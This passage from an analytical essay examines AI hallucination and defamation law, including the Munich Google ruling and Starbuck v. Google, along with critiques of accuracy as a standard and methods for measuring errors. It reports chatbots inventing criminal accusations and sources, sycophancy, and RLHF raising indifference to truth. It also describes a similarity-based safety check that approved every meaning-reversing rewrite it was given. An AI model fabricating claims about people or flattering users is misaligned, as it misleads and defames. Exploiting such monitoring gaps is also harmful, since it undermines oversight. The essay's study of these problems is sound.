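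This is a persuasive reason not to treat an AI Overview like a newspaper column. Nobody at Google had considered the publishers and decided that they were dishonest. But readers may have an interest in an assessment even if nobody holds it. A model that compared complication rates and ranked Dr Lund last could help patients, and it would be odd to give the ranking less protection than a neighbour's careless remark. The false basis of Google's opinions is a stronger reason for the injunction, and it would apply to a human author too. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius make a similar argument about data protection law, but go further and say that an opinion itself can be inaccurate.

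The German definition also covers the claim that Dr Lund privately regrets her case, because the court counts states of mind as facts. If a judge thought that the claim damaged her reputation, perhaps because it implies that she did something wrong, the chatbot company would have to show that she has regrets, which it almost certainly could not do.

#### How far the ruling reaches

The judgment grants an interim injunction, for which the parties have to make their facts credible but need not fully prove them. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000. Google argued that an injunction was unnecessary because the text had disappeared. The court disagreed because Google had not given a binding promise and, even by its own account, could not rule out that the algorithm would produce the statements again. This concern was reasonable, since a language model can give different answers to the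 same question.

According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, this is the first German ruling to hold Google directly responsible for defamatory AI Overviews. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* lists the injunction as in force. A court of first instance issued the injunction, and an appeal would go to Munich's Higher Regional Court, which might decide differently whose statements the overviews are.

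xAI faced such an order in Germany before Google did. In September 2025, a Hamburg court issued an injunction against the company after its chatbot Grok wrote on the social network X that Campact, a campaign group funded by donations, received taxpayers' money. Whether it did was a plain question of fact, so the case did not raise the problem of opinions that nobody holds.

### Starbuck v. Google

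Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. His *Complaint* (2025) accuses the company of spreading lies about him through its AI products for nearly two years, though the claim concerns 22 outputs from August to October 2025. These included statements that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a 2001 assault conviction, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Starbuck says the chatbot invented all of this, along with the sources it gave. Google has not argued that any of it is true.

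In December 2023, long before he sued, Starbuck complained on X that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. His letters of 31 July and 12 August 2025 reached Google's legal department before any of the 22 outputs appeared.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a Delaware judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win. On 24 July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss any part of the case.

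Google argued that Starbuck had not said who received the statements. Adams considered it enough that two people had approached Starbuck about things they had read in a Google AI product. Starbuck also relied on output from the chatbot stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not claim the chatbot habitually produced falsehoods and then rely on its output. Adams answered that the figure was at least possible.

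The other main dispute was about actual malice. Adams reasoned that Starbuck's letters might have identified the same false statements and reached the people responsible, who might then have done nothing. She also let him rely on the chatbot's "admission" that Google had deliberately biased it against people whose politics Google executives disliked. Claims Journal (2026) quotes her explanation that the court will not disregard this theory, "sensational" as it may be, before the parties have exchanged evidence.

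Both of the chatbot's statements about itself are weak evidence. A language model can invent a number of users or a motive for its makers in the same way it invents a criminal conviction. Unless Google had given the chatbot access to usage records, it probably invented the figure of 2,843,917. The letters matter more, because they could show that people at Google knew about particular errors and did not correct them.

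Google also argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, required him to describe some damage and that he had not done so. Adams found Starbuck's account of emotional distress sufficient. Starbuck had said he feared that someone would attack him or his family over crimes he had not committed.

Google relied on *Walters* throughout. Adams found it of little help, partly because Delaware law does not require the recipient to believe the statement. *Walters* was also a ruling on evidence, and neither side in *Starbuck* had been required to produce any yet. Walters's case had also got past this stage, and he lost sixteen months later.

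Adams left most of the new questions open. Google had accepted, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, so she did not rule on that. Starbuck still has to show who received the outputs and that particular people at Google acted with actual malice. When teams build and manage the system, it may be hard to say whose state of mind counts.

### Whether a warning changes what a sentence asserts

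OpenAI warns in its terms of use that output "may not always be accurate" and may misdescribe real people. In *Walters*, the company argued that because of such warnings, no reasonable person could take the summary as stating facts. AEI compares this argument with a case about a magazine's parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell, in which readers understood that an outrageous story about him was a joke. If a warning has the same effect, a chatbot's false answer is not a factual claim about the person it names.

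The best argument for OpenAI's position is that context is part of meaning. Readers don't treat a line in a novel as news, and someone who has repeatedly read that a program invents things should treat its text as a draft to check. If courts ignored the warnings, a company might have to pay damages for mistakes it had told its users to expect.

In a good reply on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Walters's lawyers compared OpenAI to a gossip who begins every accusation with "this may not be true, but". Most people would still hold the gossip responsible, because the listener hears the accusation and may well believe it.

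The comparison with parody also has a weakness, because readers know that a parody they recognise is not a factual report, but from a general warning they learn only that some answers are wrong. Suppose a chatbot reports 95% of tribunal verdicts correctly and displays that figure. A patient who reads that the tribunal found Dr Lund guilty should still think that it very probably did, and will probably choose another surgeon.

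The Munich court did not accept that readers' ability to check an overview protects Google. German courts already hold newspapers responsible for a front-page headline that makes a complete statement by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The court applied the same reasoning to the overviews, which were complete statements with links that readers could choose to follow. It also noted that the text contained no sign that it might be unreliable, and that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links before believing it.

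Adams declined to decide the effect of Google's warnings without evidence about what they said, how prominent they were, and whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. These questions are sensible because a warning in the terms of use is different from one beside the answer, and neither will reach someone who sees only a copied sentence or a screenshot.

The three rulings are easier to reconcile if we separate general warnings from specific ones. The warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" applies equally to Dr Lund's true qualification and to the false verdict, so it affects how much a reader should trust each sentence but not what the sentence asserts. ChatGPT's message to Riehl that it could not open the link was more informative, because a reader who remembered it would know that the summary could not be based on the document. Google's later overviews also included a specific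 warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. A chatbot that added "I found no record of the verdict, and this may concern another surgeon" would make a weaker claim about Dr Lund than one that simply called her guilty.

Goldman warns that if general disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, people will have nothing left to sue over. Cason did not have to rule that they are enough, because Riehl had the specific warnings and did not believe the accusation. Even if a court decided that a general warning did not change what a reader would take the words to say, it could still count the warning as evidence of care, as Cason did when she considered actual malice. That could protect a company from paying damages in the United States, but it would be less useful in Germany, where someone who wants a false statement stopped does not have to prove fault.

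## The view that factual accuracy is too narrow a standard

A chatbot can mislead a patient with only true sentences. Asked about a doctor's record, for example, it might answer: "Dr Lund qualified in 2009. In 2021, a tribunal heard a malpractice case against her. Surgical malpractice can cause permanent injury." Many readers would conclude that Dr Lund had probably harmed someone, because the answer leaves out that the tribunal found her not guilty.

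A checker who compared each claim with the medical register would find nothing false, so the answer would not be a hallucination under Liu and colleagues' definition. The answer might also stay the same however the patient worded the question. The law offers somewhat more protection, because a court in a defamation case would ask how a reasonable reader would understand the answer, and might decide that it implies guilt. Article 16 of the GDPR also gives people a right to have incomplete data completed, so Dr Lund could ask the company to add the verdict. But someone must notice the problem and complain before either remedy can work, and neither applies when the misleading answer is about a drug or a war.

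Some critics conclude that factual accuracy is too narrow a standard for language models, though they disagree about what to add to it.

### Careless speech

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, use the term "careless speech" for language model output that lacks appropriate care for truth. They think the greatest risk comes from subtle errors, oversimplifications and bias in a confident tone, rather than from obvious inventions. These subtler faults can convince experts as well as laypeople.

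Their definition has two parts. First, the text must respond to a request for factual information, and an average user must reasonably take it as true. Even "What is the best way to cook a steak?" counts, because a good answer has to refer to real cooking techniques. Second, the text must have at least one of these faults:

- It contains false or invented statements.
- It relies mainly on one viewpoint or school of thought.
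- It is correct but lacks context that readers need to interpret it.
- It gives no sign of uncertainty where there should be one.
- It cites no sources for its factual claims.
- It cites sources that it is not based on.
- It summarises a source wrongly.

The answer about Dr Lund's tribunal is careless speech because it lacks vital context. The Munich publishers' case involved several of the other faults, since Google's overview made false claims and linked to a warning about a different company. Wachter and colleagues give a similar example. In December 2023, Bing's chatbot was asked why Boris Johnson had been indicted and described a political scandal, although nobody had indicted the former British prime minister. The answer mixed up facts about Johnson and Donald Trump, and linked to a *Financial Times* article about both men's troubles.

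Wachter and colleagues are concerned with the immediate harm of being misinformed and with a slower, collective harm as errors spread and enter the training data of later models. They set aside injuries to particular people, which existing law already covers. They compare the slower harm to what happened to the Scots edition of Wikipedia. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote most of it by looking up English words one at a time in a dictionary and keeping the English sentence structure. Few people read the pages, so the mistakes survived. When Wachter and colleagues later tested ChatGPT, it answered as though Scots were English in an accent. The teenager did not use a language model, so the case shows how errors can enter a trusted source but doesn't show how often chatbots introduce them.

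### The proposed duty

Wachter and colleagues propose a legal duty to minimise careless speech for companies that provide general-purpose models or specialised tools, such as a chatbot that helps to decide which patients need urgent care. The companies would have to align their models with "ground truth" and draw on diverse sources, instead of reproducing whatever appears most often in the training text. They would also have to report on how they do this and consult local people on contentious topics. Wachter and colleagues want the public involved so that no single company or government decides what is true.

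They found no general duty of this kind in EU law. Freedom of expression protects even incorrect statements unless they infringe someone's rights, and human rights law mainly binds public bodies. Scientists, teachers, archivists and advertisers have some duties to be truthful, but it is unclear whether these extend to a company whose chatbot does some of the work of each. Liability law usually requires a concrete injury or loss, which is hard to show when the damage is to shared knowledge.

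A new truth duty would restrict companies' freedom to conduct a business, but the EU's Court of Justice allows such restrictions in the public interest. For example, it upheld a ban on marketing wine as "easily digestible". The duty might be lawful on the same grounds if a court accepted that careless speech is comparable to a threat to public health. Wachter and colleagues admit that this would be difficult to argue from earlier cases alone.

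Wachter and colleagues find the most promising precedent in a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. When people typed the name of a food-supplement company's chairman into Google, autocomplete suggested "fraud" and "Scientology". The court held that the suggestions infringed his rights. It reasoned that users expect a suggestion to have some real connection with what they typed, even though an algorithm bases it on other people's searches. Wachter and colleagues argue that a court could apply the same reasoning to chatbots.

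However, Google only had to act once someone told it about the problem, and the man won because the suggestions damaged his reputation. The 2026 Munich injunction applied stricter rules to AI Overviews, but it also protected a reputation, so neither ruling would help a student who gets a one-sided account of a war.

### Whether chatbots are indifferent to truth

In 2024, the Glasgow philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that "hallucination" is the wrong word. To hallucinate is to perceive something that isn't there, and a language model perceives nothing. It doesn't lie either, because a liar has to believe that a statement is false. The philosophers prefer "bullshit", Harry Frankfurt's term for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Sullivan, in *Why experts are using the word ‘bullshit’ to describe AI’s flaws*, illustrates the idea with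 a used-car salesman who would use the same sales talk whether it was true or false.

The philosophers' argument works whether or not ChatGPT has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey the truth. If it has some, they come from its design, which is to produce text that resembles human writing. Such text is often true, but much of what a good bullshitter says is also true. They conclude that ChatGPT produces at least "soft" bullshit, which is text produced without concern for truth. They distinguish it from a rock, which also has no concern for truth, because ChatGPT produces text that looks like statements of fact. They are less certain that it produces "hard" bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is doing.

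On this view, true answers are bullshit too, because a chatbot uses the same process whether it gives 2016 or 2015 as the year Dr Lund joined her clinic. "Bullshit" therefore describes the system, and Dr Lund can't use the word to work out which answers need correcting. Hicks told Sullivan that the term helps consumers and regulators understand why models often get things wrong.

The best reply comes from Wachter and colleagues. Frankfurt's bullshitter wants only to convince people. That description fits a model trained only to predict text, but developers also train chatbots to be truthful, among other aims such as being helpful. Similarly, makers calibrate thermometers, and we judge a thermometer by whether its readings are right even though it has no concern for the temperature.

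Others object that the label "bullshit" is too sweeping. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, wants memorable concepts for specific kinds of bad output instead of blanket moral judgements. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”* argues that the charge fits another model, DeepSeek, better than ChatGPT. If models do differ in this way, text prediction alone can't explain their indifference to truth, since they all predict text, and researchers have to measure it.

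*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people rate highly. The experiments measured how much this training increased indifference to truth in two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, and which forms of bullshit were most likely to lead users into poor decisions. A separate test of political answers used five other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper concludes that the training systematically produces bullshit. This is plausible, since Wachter and colleagues cite research in which raters preferred answers that sounded assertive or matched their existing beliefs. But the two Llama models are from 2023 and 2024, and current chatbots may behave differently.

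Measuring indifference is harder than counting errors, because a tester has to distinguish it from ignorance. Suppose a chatbot writes that the tribunal found Dr Lund guilty. If signals inside the model also point to a guilty verdict, the model has made a mistake. If they point to "not guilty", its statement conflicts with its own information. The finding about training also gives some support to Wachter and colleagues' reply, because if training can increase a model's indifference to truth, different training could presumably reduce it.

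### The accuracy paradox

In *Accuracy paradox*, a later version of *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2026) argue that emphasizing accuracy too much can increase harm. As answers become more reliable, people check them less and are more likely to believe the remaining errors. Regulators may also assume that a system with a high accuracy score is safe. Li and colleagues still want developers to improve accuracy, but alongside other safeguards, such as having models express uncertainty.

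They use "hallucination" for much more than false statements. The table shows their seven categories with invented examples about Dr Lund.

| Category | Example | Does it include a false claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | "A tribunal found Dr Lund guilty" | Yes |
| Consistency | A user asks for a translation of her biography and gets a summary | No |
| Reference | The answer cites a newspaper article that does not exist | Yes |
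| Sycophancy | A patient mentions having chosen her, and the chatbot praises the patient's excellent judgement | Nothing to check |
| Consensus illusion | The answer gives the case for her usual operation but not the objections of other surgeons | No |
| Oversimplification | "Her complication rate is twice the average", without the fact that she treats the sickest patients | No |
| Prompt sensitivity | A frightened patient gets more reassurance than a calm one with the same condition | Possibly |

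Sycophancy, consensus illusion and oversimplification are the main additions to the usual definitions. Sycophancy includes excessive praise, a deferential tone and facts slanted to please. In the example, sycophancy might stop the patient from considering other surgeons. A consensus illusion presents one position as if everyone held it. An oversimplified answer leaves out details that would change its meaning, as the answer about Dr Lund's tribunal did.

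The boundaries between the categories are not always clear. Li and colleagues list "9.11>9.8" as a logical inconsistency, but it is also false. Two testers could easily put the same answer in different categories and so report different rates for each category.

### Trustworthiness, autonomy and social progress

Li and colleagues contrast accuracy with three other goals. The first is trustworthiness, which requires that an answer has a sound basis, that users don't rely on it too much, and that they can find out how the system reached it. One of their examples is a reference to a nonexistent academic article, with real authors, a real journal and a plausible title. Someone who checked only those parts would find nothing wrong.

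This is a good warning against checking parts in isolation, but it is less convincing as a case against accuracy. Citing an article implies that it exists, and a search would show that this one does not. Li and colleagues also describe accuracy as success at predicting tokens or matching a benchmark, which makes it easy to argue that accuracy is not truth. Fact-checking methods that compare claims with outside evidence come closer to truth than that description suggests.

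The second goal, autonomy, is people's ability to make up their own minds. In 2025, a paying ChatGPT user reported that during a conversation about sushi, the chatbot had recommended a nutrition programme and given a working link. An OpenAI engineer replied that this was a hallucination and that the company did not run ads. Whatever the cause, the problem was that the recommendation had little to do with the conversation, and a fact-checker might have found nothing false in it.

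Li and colleagues also cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4 tried to change people's opinions. When it tailored its arguments to the individual, it outperformed human persuaders in 64.4% of cases. This is good evidence that a model can be very persuasive, but it does not show that greater accuracy makes a model more persuasive.

The third goal, social progress, depends partly on a diversity of viewpoints, which Wachter and colleagues say chatbots could reduce. A model that has learned to predict common text tends to reproduce the majority's account of events. If a million students ask about the same war and get the same correct but one-sided answer, every answer might pass a fact-check while the minority's account slowly disappears. Safety training can have a similar effect if it makes a model refuse to discuss subjects such as genocide. Wachter and colleagues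 do not measure how often this happens, and they say the long-term effects are extremely difficult to identify.

### Whether better accuracy makes people less careful

The accuracy paradox is a claim about human behaviour. Its weaker form is that people are less likely to notice an error made by a more accurate system. Its stronger form is that greater accuracy can therefore leave more people misled.

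If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong and *c* is the share of those errors that users catch, then *e*(1 − *c*) is the share of answers that mislead someone. The figures below are invented.

| Chatbot | Wrong answers | Errors that users catch | Errors believed per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10% | 60% | 40 |
| Slightly improved version | 5% | 10% | 45 |
| Much improved version | 2% | 10% | 18 |

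Users believe 90% of the errors made by either improved version, compared with 40% of those made by the old one, so the weaker claim is true. But only the slightly improved version misleads more people than the old one. The much improved version makes only 20 errors per 1,000 answers, so it would mislead fewer people than the old version even if nobody checked its answers.

This assumes that people keep asking the same questions. If greater accuracy encouraged patients to use a chatbot to choose medicines as well as recipes, total harm could rise even as the error rate fell. Li and colleagues argue that if even 0.1% or 0.2% of answers are wrong, users in law and medicine will struggle to know which ones to trust. This is reasonable because few people would check a thousand answers to find one or two errors. But whether they would be better off without the chatbot depends on how often their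 other sources are wrong.

To support the claim that accuracy leads to overtrust, Li and colleagues cite a 2024 experimental study of overreliance on AI and an earlier article by Li. They did not run an experiment to test the claim themselves. A direct test would randomly assign people to chatbots with different error rates, plant the same mistakes in each, and count how many people noticed them.

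The chatbots in such a test would need to write in the same style, because Li and colleagues also argue that fluent, confident language makes people trust an answer. They cite a 2025 study by Okoso and colleagues in which the tone of an AI system's explanations changed people's decisions, especially among older users. If tone is the main cause of overtrust, there would be little reason to blame accuracy, and developers could reduce overtrust by having models express more doubt when they are likely to be wrong.

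### Measuring and enforcing a broader standard

A regulator enforcing a duty to minimise careless speech would need to recognise such speech. Wachter and colleagues admit that observers can justifiably disagree about whether a particular output qualifies. Some of the faults they list are fairly easy to check, such as a citation to an article that does not exist or a summary that contradicts its source, but others require much more judgement.

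Missing context is one of these, because every answer leaves something out. A regulator could borrow from the test for substantial truth in American defamation law and ask whether the missing fact would change what a reasonable reader concludes. The tribunal's verdict clearly would, while the presiding judge's name would not. People would still disagree about cases in between, such as whether an answer about a surgeon's complication rate must explain how ill the patients were.

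Deciding when an answer represents enough viewpoints is even harder. A question about the causes of a war may need several, but an answer that gave equal space to people who deny the war happened would be worse than a one-sided one. The proposed duty would require companies to align their models with ground truth and to represent a range of sources, and these aims can conflict. Wachter and colleagues would rely partly on public consultation to settle contentious cases, which might produce different rules in different countries.

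Sycophancy is easier to measure. A tester could ask a chatbot the same question several times, sometimes adding that the user believes one thing and sometimes the opposite, and see whether the answer changes to match. But flattery and invented court verdicts are very different problems. If a regulator combined them in one hallucination score, a company could improve its score by reducing flattery, even if its chatbot still accused innocent people of crimes. Separate measures would avoid this and fit Routledge's request for more specific concepts.

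A narrower duty might cover only false statements, invented sources, inaccurate summaries and omissions that reverse an answer's meaning. Regulators could probably enforce it more consistently, and it would cover the answer about Dr Lund's tribunal. But it would leave out flattery and one-sidedness, which are among the main reasons these critics find factual accuracy too narrow a standard.

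## How much one wrong word in an answer matters

If a tribunal found Dr Lund not guilty and a chatbot writes that it found her guilty, the chatbot has left out one word. Someone who marks each token would find nearly all of the answer correct. Someone who marks each claim would count the verdict as one false claim among several. Someone who marks whole answers might reject everything, including the year she qualified, which is correct. Researchers who test models disagree about which of these units to judge, and their choice affects which errors they find and how bad a model looks.

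### Small edits that change the truth

Adding the three letters "not" to "birds can fly" makes a true sentence false, while the same edit to "penguins can fly" makes a false sentence true. We can therefore infer little about an edit's effect on truth from its size or type.

One simple, common way to compare two sentences is to divide twice the number of words they share by the total number of words in both. Identical sentences score 1. The sentences in the table are invented.

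| True sentence | Changed sentence | Word overlap | Still true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tribunal found her not guilty | A tribunal found her guilty | 0.91 | No |
| The usual dose is 0.5 mg | The usual dose is 5.0 mg | 0.83 | No |
| The tribunal suspended Dr Holm | The tribunal suspended Dr Lund | 0.80 | No |
| The surgeon started work in 2016 | The surgeon began work in 2016 | 0.83 | Yes |

The false guilty verdict gets the highest score, and the harmless synonym scores the same as a tenfold overdose. A true paraphrase, "In 2021 the panel cleared Dr Lund of wrongdoing", scores much lower, at only 0.32 against "A tribunal found her not guilty of malpractice in 2021".

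One word can also change how certain a claim sounds. *HalluScore* classifies a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model states it as fact, but only as an error if the model expresses doubt. Adding "possibly" to a false claim that a surgeon was found guilty could therefore change its label from hallucination to error, but a patient who read it might still choose another surgeon.

### Why similarity scores miss these changes

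Embeddings should do better than word counts, because developers use them to compare meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists, and a score of 1 means they point in the same direction.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a safety check in a system of AI agents. The check was supposed to raise an alarm if a rewritten instruction had a cosine similarity below 0.60 with the original. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it caught none of them, because the lowest score was 0.83. In one rewrite, an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness became an instruction to administer it, and the pair scored 0.96. The scores were least useful for changes of quantity and from "must" to "should".

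This happens partly because people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. In Frias's examples, about 72% of the distinct words in a typical reversed pair appeared in both sentences, compared with about 6% for a full restatement. In 13 of 18 tests on pairs like these, embeddings scored every reversal as closer to the original than every faithful restatement was.

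Frias then compared reversals with paraphrases that had the same word overlap. The two best of nine embedding set-ups told the two apart fairly well, with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.90. AUC is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen faulty item a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. So embeddings contain some information about meaning, but in ordinary text differences in wording outweigh it. Switching to a better embedding model did not fix the safety check. The test sets were small, with ten pairs in each category, and a single annotator labelled them.

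Larger tests have also found that similarity to a correct answer is a poor guide to accuracy. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) compared what models wrote about people with correct descriptions. Average similarity was 0.88 for about 84,500 answers in which the model recognised the person and 0.80 for about 43,800 in which it did not, and the two groups overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them. An invented biography of a computer scientist can name the right field and get everything else wrong. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), word overlap detected hallucinations in 5,000 test items with an AUC of 0.42, and cosine similarity did so with an AUC of 0.41. A classifier that used a model's internal activations reached 0.86.

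Testing on artificial errors can hide a detector's weaknesses. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports that embedding-based detectors raised no false alarms when the errors came from swapping answers between questions. On HaluEval, whose errors stay on topic and sound plausible, the detectors flagged every correct answer as well. The paper predicts that embedding-based detection will become less effective as models improve, which makes sense if better models make fewer obviously off-topic errors.

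Embeddings are more useful for comparing several answers to the same question. In *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026), this comparison detected hallucinations about as well as a slower model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, although embeddings may be less reliable in specialised fields such as biomedicine. The method would probably help less with Dr Lund's starting year, because sentences that differ only in the year (2015 or 2016) are likely to have very similar embeddings.

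### What a token's probability measures

A token's probability measures how likely the model is to write that token next, not how likely the claim is to be true, so it isn't necessarily a better guide to accuracy than a similarity score. After "Dr Lund", the probability might be split between "joined", "started at" and "moved to" even if the model always gives the right year. After "the tribunal found her", "guilty" might have a high probability just because the phrase is common.

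Averaging can also hide the one token that matters. Suppose a model gives nine of a sentence's ten tokens a probability of 95% and the other, the year, a probability of 25%. Perplexity is based on the geometric mean of these probabilities, which is 83%. A sentence whose ten tokens each had a probability of 83% would have the same perplexity, although none of its tokens would be as unlikely as the year.

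In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) compared such measures with probes. The probes are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations at each token to detect false entities, such as false names, dates and citations. The table gives the AUC for Llama-3.3-70B. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over possible next tokens, while semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across several answers. The adapted probe also makes small changes to the model itself.

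| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Adapted probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Token probabilities have some connection with truth, especially in short answers. A trivia question usually has one right answer, so a low probability often reflects uncertainty about the fact. In a long answer, a name may have a low probability only because the model could have mentioned many other true things at that point.

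### Counting claims and counting answers

A low error rate per claim can still mean that many answers contain an error. If a share *p* of claims are false, errors are independent, and an answer has *n* claims, the chance of at least one false claim is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of a model's claims are false, an answer with five claims has about a 10% chance of containing at least one false claim. The chance is about 45% for 30 claims and 87% for 100. To get 95% of its 30-claim answers entirely right, the model would have to reduce its error rate per claim to about 0.17%.

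Errors within an answer are probably correlated. If a chatbot confuses Dr Lund with another surgeon, it may get her training, her clinic and her tribunal all wrong. An early mistake can also lead to later ones.

When 2% of claims are false, anywhere from 2% to 60% of 30-claim answers can contain an error, depending on how the errors are distributed. These answers contain 0.6 false claims on average, and dividing 0.6 by the average number of errors in a faulty answer gives the share of answers that are faulty. If no answer has more than one error, the share is 60%, which is higher than the 45% expected if errors were independent. If errors always come in threes, it is 20%. If the claims in each answer are either all true or all false, it is 2%.

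We can compare this arithmetic with OpenAI's published chart of ChatGPT traffic. The last column is calculated from the chart's other figures, assuming that errors are independent and that every response contains the average number of claims.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Responses expected to have any incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 29% |
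| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 48% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 66% |

The middle column is much lower than the last, partly because it includes only major errors. Clustering and differences in response length may also contribute to the gap, but we can't separate these causes using the chart. The size of a measured improvement depends on the unit. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking had 65% fewer errors per claim but 78% fewer responses with a major error.

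Marking a whole answer wrong for one error makes sense when a reader will act on all of it, as with a schedule of drug doses. But this penalises long answers, so a developer could improve the score by making a chatbot say less. Judging each claim separately avoids this, but a developer could then lower the error rate by padding answers with obvious truths.

Some whole-answer scores try to reflect both the number of errors and their severity. *HumaniBench* (2025) has graders score hallucination from 0 to 100. One small invented detail among many correct facts should leave the score low, while several should raise it significantly. A major false fact counts as more severe than a minor one, so a grader has to decide how heavily to weigh the false verdict on Dr Lund against the true statements around it.

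### Marking the exact words

Another approach is to highlight the wrong words. SemEval-2025, a set of research competitions, included a task called Mu-SHROOM, in which 43 teams built systems to mark hallucinated passages in answers in 14 languages. The organisers found that human annotators often disagreed about what to mark. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes one team's system, which had several language models mark each answer to imitate a group of annotators. The team later called for an annotation method that handles disagreement better and takes severity into account.

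*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor in which models answered questions about images. Its 27 teams had to estimate the probability that each character in an answer belonged to a hallucination. One score, intersection over union, divides the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked by the number that either marked. The best systems averaged 0.51 on this score across Chinese, English, French and Italian.

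The systems did not necessarily miss half the errors, because the score depends on exactly which characters they marked. Suppose someone was born in 2001 and an answer says "born in 2002". If the annotators mark only "2002" and the system marks the whole phrase, they agree on 4 of 12 characters and the score is 0.33, although both found the error. The scoring rule also counts every character that at least one annotator marked, so one annotator's wide highlight increases the number of characters every system has to match.

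In one example from the task, annotators disagreed about a model's description of a protest banner. The model wrote that the writing "includes mathematical symbols such as a fraction and an equation with a negative sign". One highlight begins at "includes" and another at "mathematical". One annotator also marked "a fraction and" and "with a negative sign" separately, as a different type of error. Later in the same answer, every annotator marked the word "smiley" in a description of a face.

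Such disagreements have several causes. Obeso and colleagues note that in "born in 2002", only the final token, "02", may be wrong, yet nobody would naturally read "02" as a separate mistake. An error can also be in the relation between two real things. If Dr Holm testified against Dr Lund and a chatbot writes that Dr Lund testified against Dr Holm, both names are real but in the wrong order. The false guilty verdict is even harder to mark, because the error is a missing word. An annotator could mark "guilty", "found her guilty" or the whole sentence, and none of these is clearly right.

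Annotators agree more about clearer errors. The SHROOM-Visions data include 1,600 answers into which people deliberately inserted errors, and annotators agreed more about these errors than about those made by models. This is not surprising, since the writers planted specific mistakes. The planted errors may still be useful for testing detectors, because detectors ranked in much the same order on them as on real errors.

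Marking entities also lets a system warn readers while the model is still writing. Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label the entities on which they trained and tested their probes. In a separate check, this labelling process caught 81% of 904 planted errors but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. On long answers, their best probe for Llama-3.3-70B found about 72% of the entities labelled as hallucinated when it was set to wrongly flag 10% of the supported ones. That could help an editor decide what to check first, but it would leave many errors unmarked. The researchers also tried stopping the model whenever a probe detected a likely error, but to reduce hallucinations meaningfully this way, they lost about half of the correct answers.

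### Weighting errors by severity

Highlighting shows where an error is but not how bad it is, so some researchers want to give serious errors more weight. *HalluDetect* (2025), a system for checking legal chatbots, has a language model rate each hallucination from 1 to 5 and drops those rated below 4. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) gives more weight to errors about scientific concepts connected to many others, such as a central protein, because a mistake there can lead to further mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy: Risk-Sensitive Evaluation of Hallucinated Medical Advice* (2026) looks for language that could cause harm if acted on, such as treatment instructions, without judging whether the answer is correct.

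The same error would get different weights under these proposals. A wrong dose of a rarely studied drug, for example, might count for little if errors are weighted using a map of scientific concepts, but for a lot if they are weighted by medical risk.

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, measures how a model's errors are distributed by severity instead of reducing them to one weighted score. The study tested 21 open models on 10,000 questions and rated each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (fabricated) in steps of half a point. It then borrowed a formula for the frequency of earthquakes:

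log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm

Here N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least *m*, *a* reflects the total number of errors, and *b* describes how quickly errors become rarer as they get worse. Models with the same error rate can have different values of *b*. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were both wrong on 58.6% of the questions, but *b* was 0.655 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.122 for Ministral-14B. At the severe end of the scale, errors became about 4.5 times rarer with each extra point of severity for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 13 times rarer for Ministral-14B.

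People can rate severity fairly consistently. On 519 answers, the average ratings of Wang's three human experts had a reliability of 0.85, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.55 for the average ratings of two model judges. But the rankings of models depended heavily on the scale. When Wang reduced the nine levels to five, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original.

Agreement on a scale also doesn't show that the scale measures harm. The top of Wang's scale is for confidently invented information, so an invented middle name for a minor poet could score higher than a dangerously wrong dose that the model had mixed up rather than invented.

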